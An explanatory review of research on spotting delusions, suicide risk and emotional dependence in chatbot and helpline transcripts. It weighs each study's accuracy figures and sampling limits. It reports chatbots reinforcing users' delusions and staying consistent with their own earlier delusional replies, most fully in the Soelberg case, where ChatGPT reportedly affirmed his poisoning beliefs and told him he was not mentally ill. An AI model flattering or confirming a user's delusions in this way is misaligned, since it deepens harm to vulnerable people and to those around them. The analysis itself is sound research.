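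The human majority was sometimes wrong too. In one message, a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth, and two of the three raters decided this did not misrepresent its abilities. The team reviewed the disagreements and concluded that it probably did.

The 560 messages were also not a random sample of the logs. For each label, the team took ten messages that the LLM had marked as matches and ten chosen at random, because a fully random sample would have contained almost no examples of the rare labels. In the random half, the LLM applied a label 49 times and the human majority agreed 19 times, a precision of 39%, compared with 66% in the other half. Kappa between the LLM and the majority fell to 0.45. The random half is a better guide to how the tool would perform on a whole archive, where the most common labels produce most of the flags. The LLM seems to have applied some of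 those labels too freely. The majority accepted only 4 of its 13 flags for "grand significance", a label the LLM gave to more than a third of the chatbot's messages.

The small sample overstated how often the LLM's flags for violent thoughts were correct. The majority accepted 8 of the 10 flags in the sample, but when the team read every such flag, it confirmed only 62%. For suicidal thoughts the two results were close, at 80% in the sample and 85% in the full review.

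### How many delusional messages the LLM missed

Mehta and colleagues used the same labels to study how delusions develop over a conversation. For users' messages, they report a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.53 among the human raters. These figures match the results for the 20 messages in the earlier appendix, where the raters accepted 8 of the LLM's 12 flags and the LLM flagged 8 of the 10 messages the raters considered delusional. With so few messages, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.39 to 0.86 for precision and 0.49 to 0.94 for recall.

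The recall figure has a more serious problem. Half of the sample consisted of messages the LLM had already flagged, which left few unflagged messages in which to find missed cases. The raters judged 2 of the 8 unflagged messages to be delusional, and those 8 presumably all came from the random half.

The LLM flagged 15.3% of all users' messages as delusional, or 153 in every 1,000. At a precision of 67%, about 102 of those flags would be correct. If a quarter of the other 847 messages were delusional, as in the sample, the LLM would have missed about 212 and its recall would be about one-third. This rough estimate rests on only two messages, far too few to support it, and the true recall could be much higher. But the 0.80 doesn't show what share of the delusional messages in the full logs the LLM caught.

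### Why the researchers don't want the labels used on people

Moore and colleagues' labels cannot be used to identify who is deluded, partly because the researchers had no ordinary users for comparison. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so nobody knows how often the labels would apply to people without delusions. Some would apply very often, since the LLM found praise or encouragement in about 65% of the chatbots' messages, and many contented users must receive the same. The researchers also had no medical outcomes to check the labels against.

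They recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to read. They also suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step into the conversation, but warn that it remains hard to flag chats accurately without many false positives. Mehta and colleagues set stricter limits, ruling out the use of their method for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement. They say the labels capture the content of messages, not conviction, distress or clinical state. They worry that a wrong label could stigmatise someone or make them lose their account, and that religious, figurative and joking messages may be especially easy to mislabel.

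### Audio diaries from people with paranoid thoughts

A better test of whether software can recognise delusions would start with people whom clinicians or researchers had already assessed. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. It used recordings from a study in which 231 Americans with at least moderate persecutory ideation (thoughts that other people intend them harm) kept audio diaries on their phones for 30 days. The researchers took one transcript per person, kept those that were long enough, and tested three LLMs on 122 of them.

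Two licensed clinical psychologists labelled the transcripts, and a third expert settled their disagreements. The psychologists initially agreed on whether a transcript contained a delusion only 61.8% of the time, even though they had written guidelines and training and the speakers were describing their own experiences in their own words. Their agreement on the intensity of the speaker's emotions was 29%, and the researchers dropped that measure from their main analysis. Emotional intensity matters here because distress is one of the features that make a delusion clinically significant.

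The LLMs did well against the settled labels. A majority vote of the three scored an F1 of 0.872 for whether a delusion was present and 0.779 for its type. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Telling the models exactly what to exclude helped mainly with identifying the type. Given only category names, they found most of the right categories but added many wrong ones, with a precision of 0.52–0.60. Definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised precision to 0.67–0.75.

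However, an F1 of 0.872 is weak evidence of how well the models would screen the public, because everyone in the study had persecutory thoughts. If three-quarters of the transcripts contained a delusion, a program that flagged every transcript would score about 0.86. The study has no diaries from people without such thoughts, so it can't show how often the models would mislabel an ordinary complaint about a bad neighbour as a delusion.

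The models also disagreed about a belief that the speaker had come to doubt. The speaker felt that people were researching them online to find things to use against them, but added that it took a while to realise how irrational such thoughts were. The psychologists labelled this persecutory, and one LLM agreed. Another rejected the label because a person who doubts a belief does not hold it with fixed conviction, which is a fair reading of the DSM definition. When the researchers had the two models debate the case, the one that had agreed with the psychologists changed its answer within one turn.

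The psychologists' labels therefore mark the kind of content that people with delusions express, whether or not the speaker fully believes it. Clinicians can usefully track this content from week to week in people already known to have paranoid thoughts, but it is less useful for deciding whether a stranger is deluded. The same debate procedure did badly on the 31 transcripts where the two models had initially disagreed, with an F1 of 0.667 for presence. The researchers attributed this to the models' tendency to agree with each other.

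### Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs

Sharma and colleagues had far more data, 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, but they measured a different thing, "reality distortion potential", which is the chance that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A small Anthropic model discarded the irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. The severe level covers replies that confirm a delusional belief or present fabricated information. The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations severe.

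This figure is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two are not comparable because Anthropic's figure counts conversations rather than users, and the rating depends mainly on what the chatbot wrote. A conversation in which a man says that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts should get the lowest rating if Claude gently disagrees, while one in which Claude makes up a fact for a healthy person could get the highest. In the conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common subject of possible distortion was a third person's thoughts or feelings.

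The researchers compared the ratings with human labels and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones, which are of most interest. The small screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so about one in ten never reached the larger model.

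Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on a false idea, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because people who act on a false belief may not come back and say so. They rated each conversation's potential to distort because a user's real values and actions usually aren't visible in it.

### How much of the text is the chatbot's doing

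In a chat log, unlike a diary, the other party's replies affect what the person writes next. The LLM labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages in Moore's logs as delusional, nearly twice the share of users' messages. One participant asked a chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into successive conversations. Even a classifier that reads only the user's messages in such a log would therefore read some text the chatbot wrote.

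Mehta and colleagues tried to measure the influence in each direction with a statistical model. For each message from a user, the model works roughly like this:

log-odds that the message is delusional = the user's baseline + the effect of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + the effect of the user's own earlier delusional messages

In the model, the effects of earlier messages add up and fade over time. A chatbot's message loses half its effect on the user in less than one of the user's turns, while the user's own messages take about 2.4 turns. A parallel equation covers the chatbot's messages. The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

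Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that a user's message would be delusional by a factor of about 1.5, and the user's own earlier delusional messages raised them by about the same factor. The strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself, with its earlier delusional messages raising the odds of later ones by a factor of about 3. These results suggest that users' delusional messages reflected the conversation as well as their own minds, and that some users might have written fewer such messages to a more sceptical partner.

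The evidence for cause and effect is limited. An experiment would have been unethical, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness or several nights without sleep, could have driven both sides of the conversation. The labels might also exaggerate the link. The LLM saw the preceding messages, including the chatbot's, when it labelled a user's message, so a delusional reply just before an ambiguous message may have made that message look delusional too.

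If the chatbot does shape what people write, the number of flags can change when a company changes its model, even if its users' mental health has not changed. People might stop writing about a belief they still hold because the new chatbot no longer goes along with it. Newer models have not removed the problem. In a later test, the Stanford group found that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models all still showed some of the behaviours from the original logs.

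### The Soelberg case

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who lived with his mother in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed her and himself in August 2025. Much of what outsiders know about his conversations with ChatGPT comes from several hours of video he posted on YouTube, in which he scrolled through them. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill, affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him, and agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

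When Soelberg asked ChatGPT to assess his mental state, it gave him a "cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion close to zero, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). His mother's estate alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the chatbot repeatedly assured him that he was "not crazy", Engadget reports. OpenAI did not address the merits of the allegations when the estate sued.

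ChatGPT had plenty of text to go on, including beliefs that many readers would have found alarming. But it had been agreeing with him for months in the same conversation, and to call him deluded, it would have had to contradict much of what it had already written. This fits well with Mehta's finding that chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier delusional messages, though one case can't confirm it. He had also switched on a memory feature that carried over details from earlier chats, so starting a new conversation did not give him a fresh opinion.

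A separate classifier that had a written definition and was not part of the conversation would probably have done better, so the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of the detectors that companies run in the background. It is better evidence against letting a chatbot judge the mental state of the person it has been talking to, especially when that person will read the answer. Soelberg may have asked the question because he still had some doubt, or only because he wanted something to show other people. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Claude conversations, in which users with elaborate persecution stories kept asking "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as proof.

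The case also shows that a log can easily make a chatbot's response look better than it was. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The Wall Street Journal reviewed his public chats and reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the chatbot had suggested emergency services in connection with the alleged poisoning. A reviewer who checked only whether the chatbot had pointed the user towards help would count that as a success, even though advising a man to report a poisoning can amount to agreeing that someone has poisoned him.

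Even a correct judgement that he was deluded would not have shown whether he was dangerous. Collins and colleagues found no specific conversation in the public chats about killing himself or his mother. The chats did describe her as an enemy, and she lived in the same house, which a clinician would have taken seriously. The full chat history might contain clearer warnings, but according to the lawsuit, OpenAI has declined to give it to the estate.

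## Suicidal crisis

Suicidal thoughts are usually easier to recognise in a transcript than delusions, because many people state them outright, as in "I've been thinking about killing myself." Moore's raters agreed closely about which messages expressed suicidal thoughts, and they confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the LLM had flagged.

Anyone deciding how to respond needs to know more than whether a person is suicidal. One suicidal person sometimes wishes they would not wake up, and another has chosen a method and a time. Both could type the same sentence, but they need very different help.

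### Levels of risk

Clinicians often grade suicidal thoughts, which they call ideation, with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists the scale's five levels of ideation, and *Piloting a Peer Support Program* gives the questions from its short screening version:

| Level | Name on the scale | What the screening question asks |
|---|---|---|
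| 1 | Wish to be dead | Whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up |
| 2 | Non-specific active suicidal thoughts | Whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves |
| 3 | Suicidal thoughts with methods | Whether they have thought about how they might do it |
| 4 | Suicidal intent | Whether they have had some intention of acting on the thoughts |
| 5 | Suicidal intent with plan | Whether they have worked out details and meant to carry them out |

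Level 1 is passive ideation, and the higher levels are active ideation. The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C SSRS Clinical Practice Screener* (2008) defines level 2 as thoughts of killing oneself without a method, intent or plan. A sixth question covers whether the person has done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life. The team running the peer support programme classed a "yes" at level 3 as moderate risk and a "yes" at level 4 or 5 as high risk. Suicidal behaviour counted as high risk if it had happened in the past three months and moderate risk if it was older.

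A person may have a detailed suicide plan and feel sure they will never act on it, or may fully intend to die and have no plan until minutes beforehand.

The five levels don't cover imminent danger because it depends on timing. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an acute risk of suicide within hours or days. The screening questions cover the past month, so someone who had a plan three weeks ago and intended to carry it out would still answer "yes" at level 5 after the crisis had passed.

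*Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies that assessed people with the Columbia scale and then followed them. Each step up the scale's ideation levels was associated with about 46% higher odds of a later non-fatal attempt. Past suicidal behaviour was associated with roughly triple the odds, about the same increase as three steps up the ideation levels. A chat log often shows what someone is thinking now, but it shows a past attempt only if they mentioned it.

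Explicit active ideation is the easiest to recognise, because the statement itself is most of the evidence. Someone who writes "I've thought about killing myself" has met the definition of level 2 unless they are joking, quoting or writing fiction. A wish to be dead is harder to recognise, since "I can't do this any more" could be about a job. Imminence is the hardest to judge, because it depends on facts that people may not think to type, such as whether they have the means beside them or whether anyone else is at home, and it can change an hour after the last message. A researcher can check a label of "suicidal thoughts" against the transcript, but checking a label of "imminent" would require knowing what the person would have done if nobody had stepped in.

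### 100 helpline histories

The best test of how well people can grade risk from chat transcripts comes from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for people up to the age of 25. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used the complete counselling histories of 100 female users aged 14 or over. Four psychologists from the service's own suicide-prevention unit, who had trained together on other cases, read every history and marked 16 risk factors as present or absent. The factors came from a nursing questionnaire and included hopelessness, a suicide plan, a recent loss and hearing voices. Five of the factors counted triple towards a total score, which placed each person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. The researchers chose the histories so that each level had 25.

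An LLM answered the same 16 questions. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the results for the prompt with worked examples, which had the best balance of errors, at the least random setting. Each row compares one level with the other three combined.

| Risk level | Alpha among the four raters | Alpha between LLM and raters | LLM sensitivity | LLM specificity |
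|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.78 | 50% | 92% |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 42% | 67% |
| High | 0.63 | 0.53 | 48% | 70% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.78 | 31% | 92% |

The psychologists agreed most about who was at low risk and least about who was at high risk. They worked under favorable conditions, with long histories, shared training, a fixed list of questions and daily experience with the same kind of user, so an alpha of 0.63 for "high" is probably near the best people can do with this questionnaire.

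The 31% sensitivity at the top level may understate the LLM's performance, because it may have rated many of the people it missed as "high" instead. Specificity at the lowest level is more informative, because it shows how often the LLM missed people at raised risk. With worked examples in the prompt, the LLM rated only 8% of the people above low risk as "low". With the same model and transcripts, changing the prompt to the bare question raised that share to 51%, and the LLM found only 6% of those at very high risk.

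The alphas between the LLM and the raters should be treated with more caution than the sensitivities and specificities. With the bare question, the LLM found one in twenty of the high-risk cases, yet its alpha for that level was 0.67. The researchers had adjusted the coefficient to allow for the raters' own disagreement, and the result clearly can't be read as an ordinary alpha. The raters' alpha for the total score was also about zero (−0.02), although they agreed well on the risk levels, which come directly from that total.

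### Which items worked

Hearing voices was the easiest item to rate. The four psychologists agreed perfectly about it, and the LLM's alpha against them was between 0.91 and 0.97. People who mention hearing voices tend to do so in plain words. Probably few users reported it, though, and the researchers warn that a handful of cases can move the score for a rare item from excellent to terrible.

Neither the psychologists nor the LLM did well on hopelessness. The psychologists' alpha was 0.62, and the LLM's was between 0.24 and 0.42, depending on the prompt. On social withdrawal, the psychologists agreed very well (0.92), but the average of the LLM's sensitivity and specificity was only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The histories therefore contained evidence of withdrawal that trained readers found but this LLM could not reliably identify. The psychologists' lower agreement on hopelessness suggests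 that the text or the definition was also part of the problem there.

For suicidal ideation, the same average was 0.80 when the LLM got worked examples. For suicide plans, the LLM found only 4% of cases when it got only the question. Its written reasoning contains errors that could explain such misses. In one case, it wrote that the patient had confirmed having a suicide plan, then concluded that there was no explicit expression of current suicidal ideation. In another, it applied a made-up rule that intense suicidal thoughts don't count as ideation without a plan or intent.

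Much of this reflects the model that Thomas and colleagues used, Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was already old when the study appeared and was compressed to run on a single graphics card. For each question, the model received only the five passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant. The typical history of a person at very high risk contained 370 messages from the user and 303 from counsellors, so the model could easily have missed a disclosure outside those five passages. Current LLMs can read a whole history at once and would probably do much better.

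The length of the histories also makes the ratings harder to interpret. The typical low-risk user had sent 74 messages, a fifth as many as the typical user at very high risk. People in worse trouble probably come back more often, but a longer history also gives a rater more chances to find each of the 16 factors. Someone who wrote three desperate messages and never returned could easily have scored low.

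### Ideation and imminence on an Israeli helpline

Two studies of Sahar, an anonymous Israeli online chat helpline, show how much harder it is to detect imminent suicide risk than suicidal ideation. In both studies, researchers listed phrases for psychological themes such as loneliness, self-harm and hopelessness, and a program counted how often each theme appeared in a chat. A logistic regression turned the counts into a probability.

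*Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) used this method to detect chats in which a user had explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts, which made up 3,097 of 17,564. The AUC was 0.847, with 72.8% precision and 48.4% recall. Levi-Belz and colleagues then tried to separate 312 chats with imminent risk from 2,997 in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts without urgent intent. The AUC fell to 0.688, with 46.7% precision and 49.2% recall.

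Part of the drop comes from a harder comparison. Grimland and colleagues tried to separate suicidal people from people with other troubles, whereas Levi-Belz and colleagues tried to separate suicidal people from one another, and both of their groups talk about wanting to die. The second comparison is the one that matters for an emergency response. Flagging at random would have given a precision of about 9%, so the classifier did better than chance, but it missed half of the chats where the risk was imminent.

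The 46.7% precision may even be too high. At the helpline's actual mix of chats, that precision and a recall of 49.2% would mean about 154 correct flags and 175 false alarms, or a specificity of about 94%. A classifier with that recall and specificity would normally have an AUC of at least 0.72. The researchers had repeated the imminent chats in their training data to make up for their rarity. If the test data also had a higher share of them than real traffic, precision on the helpline would be lower.

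In this study, "imminent" means that staff escalated the case. During the chat, a volunteer and an on-call supervisor, who was a licensed mental-health professional, decided together to bring in the police or the online child protection bureau. The label does not record whether an attempt followed. Following people up would not always show whether the decision was correct, because if the police arrive in time, a correct decision can look like a false alarm.

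The label also makes the classifier's results partly circular. Language about a specific plan and intent was the strongest sign of a chat labeled imminent, but the helpline instructs volunteers to escalate when they hear such language. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted escalation, even though they don't routinely trigger a rescue.

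Depressive symptoms, emotional pain and a feeling of being a burden were all more typical of the chats that staff did not escalate. The study's example of ordinary suicidal talk is "Sometimes I feel life is not worth living", while one of its examples of imminent risk is "I am on my way to the bridge now." The second message expresses no emotion, so a detector that scores messages by how much distress they express could wrongly rank the first person as being at higher risk.

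Talk of a plan and intent already predicted escalation a quarter of the way through a chat, but other signs, such as self-harm and loneliness, tended to emerge later. A live classifier that judged a conversation only once, near the beginning, would miss some of these later signs.

### How well psychologists agreed with the volunteers

To check the volunteers' labels, three clinical psychologists who specialised in suicide prevention read 600 Sahar chats without seeing how the volunteers had classed them. Agreement was good (Cohen's kappa = 0.731). The volunteers had labelled the chats while talking to the person, whereas the psychologists had only the transcript, which may explain some of the disagreement.

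The two Sahar papers describe this check differently. According to Levi-Belz and colleagues, the psychologists sorted 200 chats with no suicidal content, 200 with general suicide risk and 200 with imminent risk into those three groups. Grimland and colleagues report the same kappa, 0.731, for 200 non-suicidal and 400 suicidal chats and use it to support a two-way label. If the psychologists were only deciding whether a chat was suicidal, the kappa is no evidence that they could recognise imminent risk. Even if they used three groups, easy agreement about the chats that never mentioned suicide can raise a single kappa despite a lot of confusion between general and imminent risk.

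### Forum posts graded by a psychiatrist

*Beyond the Flag* tests more recent models on a more finely graded task. The researchers collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, during one week in May 2026. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and one of the researchers, sorted them into four levels derived from the Columbia scale:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide without any clear sign that the writer is at risk, for example because they are worried about a friend.
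- Ideation: the writer is hopeless, feels like a burden or wishes not to exist, but has no specific plan.
- Behavior: the writer is considering methods, has access to means or expresses urgency.
- Attempt: the writer describes a recent attempt, one in progress or an immediate plan, or is saying goodbye.

Each level calls for a different response: making sure resources are available, scheduling follow-up appointments, arranging a same-day evaluation, or sending emergency care. A system that treats every post alike will either send too many people to emergency services or do too little for those in danger.

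Two other psychiatrists labelled a random 20 of the posts without a training round, using only Kim's written definitions. The weighted kappas between pairs of raters were very high, at 0.938 to 0.957, but this form of kappa squares the distance between two labels, so a disagreement of one level counts only a ninth as much as a disagreement of three. Each pair disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, always by one level. A random 20 would also contain only about two posts from the Ideation level, which was the hardest for every automatic system. Only one psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts.

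The researchers then compared OpenAI's moderation tool for developers, which scores text for self-harm content, with LLMs prompted with Kim's definitions. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.24.

| System | Macro F1 | Exactly right | Within one level | F1 for the two upper levels against the two lower |
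|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.395 | 49% | 86% | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 59% | 89% | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 52% | 88% | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 52% | 88% | 0.789 |

The moderation tool did as well as the prompted LLMs at separating the more severe posts from the less severe, but much worse at telling the four levels apart. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. Its score of 0.860 on the first task is only modestly better than chance agreement would suggest, because nearly two-thirds of the posts belonged to the upper two levels and a program that called every post severe would have scored about 0.79.

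The gap in macro F1 has several possible causes. The moderation tool does not produce levels, so the researchers converted its scores using thresholds they set by eye, and better thresholds might have raised its score. Kim also wrote both the label definitions and the LLMs' prompt. He did so before labelling any posts, but an LLM that follows his prompt is still likely to agree with him. The researchers say that a higher score means closer agreement with this clinician, not necessarily more correct labels. They did not test the LLMs with a vague prompt, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the definitions.

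Larger models did not do better, which suggests that something other than reading ability limits performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored below the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking Haiku to reason step by step cut its score from 0.562 to 0.435. All the systems did worst on the Ideation level, with F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.32, partly because it had the fewest posts and partly because passive ideation is hard to distinguish from ordinary despair. The researchers think the text alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

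The prompted LLMs did far better on 405 single sentences that a clinician had written to illustrate the levels than on the Reddit posts. Their weighted kappas against the clinician's intended level were 0.80 to 0.90, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 0.70 on the Reddit posts to 0.88. The moderation tool fell from 0.60 to about 0.40 because it rated many of the milder sentences too severely. A sentence written to illustrate passive ideation is much clearer than anything a distressed person is likely to type, so testing a prompted LLM on invented messages will probably overstate its accuracy.

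Even the top level, Attempt, does not single out people in imminent danger. It includes both a post about an attempt last week and a post saying goodbye tonight, though the writers may be in quite different danger by the time somebody reads the posts.

### Why chatbot users are a harder case

People who write to a helpline usually want to talk about what is wrong. Everyone on r/SuicideWatch has chosen to visit a forum about suicide, so even the posts at the lowest level concern it. The researchers warn that their figures don't show how well any system would find suicidal people in general traffic. A chatbot user may ask for help with an essay and mention only in passing that they don't want to be here.

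Helpline samples also exclude some ambiguous cases before a rater sees the text. Thomas and colleagues left out people who had contacted krisenchat about somebody else, so their data would not have included the person who sent the goodbye-letter message because they were worried about a friend. The novelist would have had little reason to contact a crisis service.

A counsellor also asks questions, and the answers make the transcript easier to interpret. One krisenchat user rated the intensity of their suicidal thoughts at 65 out of 100, a figure few people would volunteer. A forum post is a single account written for strangers, with no such exchange, while a chatbot conversation develops in response to what the chatbot says and may continue for months.

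*Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* (Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer, 2022) also relied on direct questions to identify telephone callers at imminent risk. Callers were placed in this group if they said yes when asked whether they were thinking of suicide, had a plan and had the means available. A classifier trained only on the sound of the callers' voices, not their words, then separated 77 imminent-risk calls from 204 low-risk calls almost perfectly. One sign of imminent risk was a quieter voice.

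That result is much too good to expect in practice, mainly because the researchers excluded the 236 moderate-risk calls, which people find hardest to classify. But it suggests that a voice carries evidence of risk that is missing from typed text.

### Concealment and indirect language

All of these studies classify people by what they disclosed. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite an estimate that only 45.9% of people at risk disclose their suicidal thoughts, and they argue that a classifier could act as a safety net for the rest. Their own data can't support this, because all 3,309 chats they analysed came from people who had already disclosed some suicidal thinking. Grimland and colleagues come closer to supporting it. Their classifier used other themes, such as hopelessness and past attempts, to identify suicidal people, but it was still trained on chats in which users had spoken openly. Anyone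 on the helpline who hid suicidal thoughts was labelled as not suicidal, so correctly flagging them would have counted as a false alarm.

In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, about 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand. The share was 46% among psychiatric patients but only 22% in other settings, such as primary care, the armed forces and surveys of the general public. Chatbot users are more like the people in those other settings, so the share among them might also be lower than 41%.

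The people who reported no suicidal thoughts were not necessarily hiding them. Most of the studies asked about suicidal thoughts once and then followed people for years. Such thoughts can come and go within short periods, and McHugh and colleagues think many of the people who reported none probably developed them closer to their death. Some probably lied, but nobody knows how many. The share of people who had expressed suicidal thoughts ranged from 0 to 97% across the studies.

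If people develop suicidal thoughts after the assessment, a chatbot they talk to every day has an advantage over a yearly appointment. If they conceal the thoughts during the assessment, the chatbot helps only if they are more open with it than with a doctor.

People also hint at suicidal thoughts with euphemisms, such as wanting to sleep for a long time, being done, or no longer being a problem for anyone. The Sahar classifiers could recognise such phrases only if the researchers had listed them, and people who are just tired use many of the same words. An LLM can judge a phrase in context, but it still has to infer what the writer meant, which is also what made the Ideation level so hard.

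Indirect requests provide even less evidence of a suicidal crisis. Someone might ask how to schedule an email for next month, who could take over a dog's care, or what people usually write in a goodbye letter. None of these questions expresses a mental state, and nearly everyone who asks about scheduling an email has an ordinary reason. The evidence would have to come from a combination of messages, such as three of these questions within a week, after a message about losing a job. None of the four text studies tested whether a rater or a classifier could detect such a combination.

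### What people tell a chatbot

However, people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they have not shared with a clinician. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. The people around her could see that she was distressed. Her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving 2024 the daughter had used the word "depression".

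The evidence that people are generally more open with chatbots is thin, though someone might understandably prefer a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, will not cry, and seems unlikely to send anyone to hospital. Cases like this one become public because a family found something in a log, and families who found nothing would have no similar case to report. None of the helpline or forum studies compared what the same people told a chatbot and a clinician in the same week, which would be the direct test.

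Learning that a user has suicidal thoughts is also useful only if it leads to action. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources.

A chatbot can also ask directly about suicide. The Columbia screening questions are short and plain, and people can answer them on a form without a clinician present. Daray and colleagues cite research that found that asking about suicide did not plant the idea, a harm clinicians used to worry about. In one study, students at raised risk who had answered questions about suicide were less distressed afterwards than similar students who had not. Those findings come from screening programmes, and a question from a chatbot might have a different effect.

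A "yes" to "Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" would be stronger evidence than any amount of inference from scheduled emails. A "no" would be much less informative, since people who hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor can also hide them from a chatbot, and may become more likely to once they know what a "yes" triggers. *Beyond the Flag* warns that a response out of proportion to the risk can take away a place where people felt safe to disclose and discourage them from seeking help again. If that happened on a large scale, transcripts would contain fewer signs of suicidal thinking even though just as many people were having suicidal thoughts.

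## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Emotional dependence is the least clearly defined of the three conditions. Psychiatrists have long-standing definitions of delusions and suicidal thoughts, but neither of the main diagnostic manuals has an entry for dependence on a chatbot. Researchers have written several questionnaires instead, and these don't all measure the same thing. Dependence differs from fondness in the harm it does, such as lost friends, sleep or work, but this harm happens mostly outside the chat, so it appears in a transcript only if the person mentions it.

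### Competing definitions

OpenAI uses a written taxonomy to separate healthy engagement from what it calls emotional reliance. For their joint research, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used two questionnaires, which Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The three definitions differ in what they count and in who does the judging:

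| Measure | What counts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's taxonomy | Exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | The company, from the conversation |
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | Intense longing, submission, loss of autonomy, self-deception, negative feelings | The user |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, use of ChatGPT to change one's mood | The user |

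ADS-9 draws on ideas about dependence on a romantic partner, and PCUS draws on ideas about addiction. Someone could score high on both and still see their friends every weekend, so OpenAI's definition might not apply to them.

OpenAI's phrase "at the expense of" also implies that chatbot use is the cause. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening may have dropped his friends for it, or he may have had no friends to begin with, and both histories could produce the same transcript. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personas, and found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use.

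The questionnaires also overlap. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) left items on anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down out of its problematic use scale because an item on dependence in the same survey already covered each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines emotional dependence by craving, submission and self-deception, but part of its evidence is OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which is not the same as dependence.

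People's own sense of being dependent doesn't match the scales either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, but they tended to disagree with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as the other participants'. Most described something closer to a work habit, in which they could no longer start an essay or make a decision without consulting the chatbot. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

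### Two users

Suppose a woman ends every evening by telling a chatbot, "You always know how to make me feel better. Can't wait to talk to you again tomorrow." She is also married, enjoys her job and plays in a band, but she hasn't mentioned any of this to the chatbot. By OpenAI's definition she is not emotionally reliant, because the attachment does her no harm. But a detector analyzing her messages would find affection and eagerness.

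Suppose a man chats for nine hours a day and types little except "go on", "next" and "why". He sleeps four hours a night and has stopped answering his sister's calls. His log contains no affection or complaints. Very little in the text would distinguish him from a translator working through a long document with the same chatbot, or from a housebound person who enjoys hearing stories.

A questionnaire can ask for the missing facts directly. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* asked people whether they lost sleep because of excessive use, kept using chatbots despite problems, or hid how much they used them from family, friends or therapists. The man might well say yes to all of these, but he has no reason to volunteer this in a chat about something else.

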